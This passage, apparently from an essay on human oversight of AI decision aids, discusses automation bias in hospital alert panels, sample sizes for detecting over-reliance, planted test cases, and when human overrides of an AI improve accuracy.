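| Majority of members' verdicts after seeing the score | 36% |
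| Panel's final vote | 48% |

The score raised members' acceptance by ten points, which is automation bias. The panel's drift is eight points, from 40% to 48%. Counting members' second private verdicts would have produced only 36%, so the facts round and the discussion added the other 12 points. The panel also needs these figures for real alerts.

Writing down a verdict can change how people behave, so these records can't show how the panel would act without the procedure. A hospital could find out only by randomly assigning some alerts to panels that don't use the procedure.

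Panels also need to know which alerts were wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the scans it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it carefully. Patient mortality didn't change, but that doesn't show which explanation is right. Finding out would require reliably establishing whether each scan showed a clot.

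Even with reliable answers, a panel may need a great many alerts. Suppose a hospital wants to detect the gap in the COMPAS experiment, where individuals accepted 53% of wrong predictions and groups accepted 68%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the number of wrong alerts needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ (0.68 − 0.53)² ≈ 163.

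If 5% of alerts are wrong, each arm needs about 3,300 alerts to include 163 wrong ones. Collecting that many at 20 alerts a week would take three years. If 85% of alerts are wrong, each arm needs fewer than 200 alerts, so over-reliance is hardest to measure when the machine is accurate.

Comparing private and final verdicts on the same alerts is more efficient. Suppose the final verdict moves towards the machine on 20% of wrong alerts and away from it on 5%. About 85 wrong alerts would be enough to detect the shift, but if 5% of alerts are wrong, the panel would have to review 1,700 to find them.

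### Test cases with known answers

At three false alerts a week, a panel would take about a year to see 163. A hospital can shorten that wait by adding old cases with known outcomes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI that builds and tests software, recommends tracking how many planted faults reviewers catch over time. It also recommends comparing how often they override the machine with how often it is wrong, since someone who never overrides a machine that is sometimes wrong is not really reviewing it.

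Airports already do something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pictures of guns, bombs and other threats to X-rays of real bags. Screeners get frequent feedback on how well they detect these threats. At many airports, EU rules require those who miss too many to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

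In one airport study, screeners detected 88% of the added threats. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of the images judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag. If screeners can recognise a test, their score may exaggerate how well they would spot a real threat. Old alerts from real patients would avoid some of these flaws, though staff might remember the cases.

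Test cases can also improve performance directly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, only 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials (20% more) that always contained a T, and gave feedback after each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without raising more false alarms.

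When students searched for two different letters, the benefit depended on how often each one appeared in the extra trials. Tests on a ward could similarly teach a panel to notice swapped blood samples but not the effects of a steroid. Another experiment suggested that the extra trials helped by making the target seem more common, rather than by giving feedback. If the tests were all false alerts, a panel might therefore start to expect false alerts and dismiss more real ones, so the tests should include both. These studies involved individuals searching images, so they can't show whether tests reduce drift in a panel.

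### When protecting dissent lowers accuracy

A procedure that protects correct dissenters also protects mistaken ones. Let *a* be the share of the machine's recommendations that are correct, and suppose reviewers override a share *w* of its wrong recommendations and *c* of its correct ones. Overriding the machine makes decisions more accurate only if (1 − *a*)*w* is greater than *ac*, which means

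*w* ÷ *c* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

If the machine is right 75% of the time, overrides improve accuracy only when reviewers are more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If it is right 95% of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely. For the panel where only 15% of alerts are real, the ratio need only exceed about 0.18, so even poorly targeted dissent improves accuracy.

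When an AI is accurate, people who override it can easily introduce more errors than they correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. This means they were less than 1.5 times as likely to override wrong advice as correct advice, when they needed to be three times as likely to correct as many errors as they introduced. Different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad.

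*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. Above some level of accuracy, an AI does better alone than with people who neglect the correlation between its information and their own, although people who combined the evidence perfectly would always add something.

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If wrongly accepting a recommendation does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the required ratio falls to a tenth. A police force might therefore want to protect dissent about an arrest even when its software is usually right, while a company deciding which accounts to look at again might not.

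An organisation can also reserve the full procedure for selected alerts. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents methods for choosing which AI decisions an expert should check while keeping errors within a set limit. In its experiments, these methods needed fewer expert reviews than existing approaches. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) takes a similar approach to reading X-rays, comparing the AI's estimate, a radiologist's, and a radiologist's after seeing the AI's. It applies a penalty whenever a radiologist takes part, so the radiologist has to improve the decision enough to outweigh the penalty.

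In a simple version, the ward would hold a discussion only when private verdicts differ. In the earlier example, three reviewers would agree at once on about 230 of the 585 alerts. Skipping a 15-minute discussion of each would save about 170 hours of staff time. But reviewers who agree can still be wrong. In the original version of the ward example, all three members privately put the chance of sepsis at 55%, and only their written reasons could have shown that they should reject the alert. Someone should therefore compare the reasons even when the verdicts match, and the panel should discuss a random sample of unanimous cases.
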